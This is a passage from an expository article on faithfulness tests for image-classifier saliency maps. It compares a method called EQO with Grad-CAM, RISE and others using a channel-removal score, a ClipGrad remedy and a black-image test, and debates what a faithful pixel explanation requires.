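| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

EQO keeps 79 to 82 per cent of its insertion score, about twice as much as the other methods. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 left every map's score almost unchanged, so the drop comes from which channels are removed. EQO also stood out when Zhang and McMillan used earlier layers or stopped at a different probability.

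They conclude that EQO's pixels lead the network to the same class through different internal processing. ClipGrad, their remedy, blocks optimisation steps that would push the network's internal signals further from their values on the original photograph. The version of ClipGrad in the table loses much of EQO's lead in insertion, but its $\rho$ is similar to that of ordinary methods. This version also made the network predict the requested class on a black image in only about 0.1 per cent of trials.

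High confidence could explain some of EQO's result without a different route. Suppose a class leads its only rival by 2.2 in logits, which gives it a probability of 0.90. Removing channels that contribute 2.4 lowers the probability to 0.45, half its original value. If an optimised image raises the lead to 6, losing the same 2.4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.973, so almost all of it remains. EQO maximises the logit, so this effect probably inflates its $\rho$.

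The internal signals support the conclusion only partly. During insertion on VGG16, their cosine similarity to the original signals was 0.34 with EQO and 0.64 with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But the similarity was even lower with Integrated Gradients, at 0.26, and that method's $\rho$ was an unremarkable 0.357. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that removes patch tokens gave EQO 0.453 and two established methods 0.462 and 0.467, so it didn't distinguish EQO from them. The black-image test is the strongest evidence against EQO, because there is no photograph to justify the predicted class.

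### Whether a pixel map should answer for internal computation

It may seem unfair to judge a pixel map by channels, since it contains no information about them. EQO's map can be a good answer to which pixels are enough to produce the class against a given fill, whatever route the signal takes. Covert and Lee's definition of sufficiency concerns only inputs and outputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues go further and make it an axiom that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same maps. The channel test can violate this axiom. If an engineer splits one channel into two identical copies and gives each copy half the original weight, the network's outputs stay the same. But the test may stop after removing only one copy, and $\rho$ can change even though the map is as good as before.

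Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness supports the opposite view, because it refers to the model's actual reasoning. A user who asks why a network labelled a photograph "cat" wants to know about that prediction. If the highlighted pixels produce "cat" only because the network happens to respond to their jagged outline, the map gives the wrong reason, even though the output is right.

But a change in the channels a network uses doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. A network that can recognise a cat by either eye may use different channels when only one is visible. Every insertion step also changes the internal signals, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that they have no threshold at which the change makes an explanation wrong. A value near 0.8, when other methods score about 0.4, is a good reason to investigate a map. The difference between 0.36 and 0.42 is too small to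 show that one map is more faithful than another.

The black-image test avoids most of this dispute. It requires agreement only that an explanation of a photograph shouldn't rely on patterns that its own mask created, not on which channels the network ought to use.
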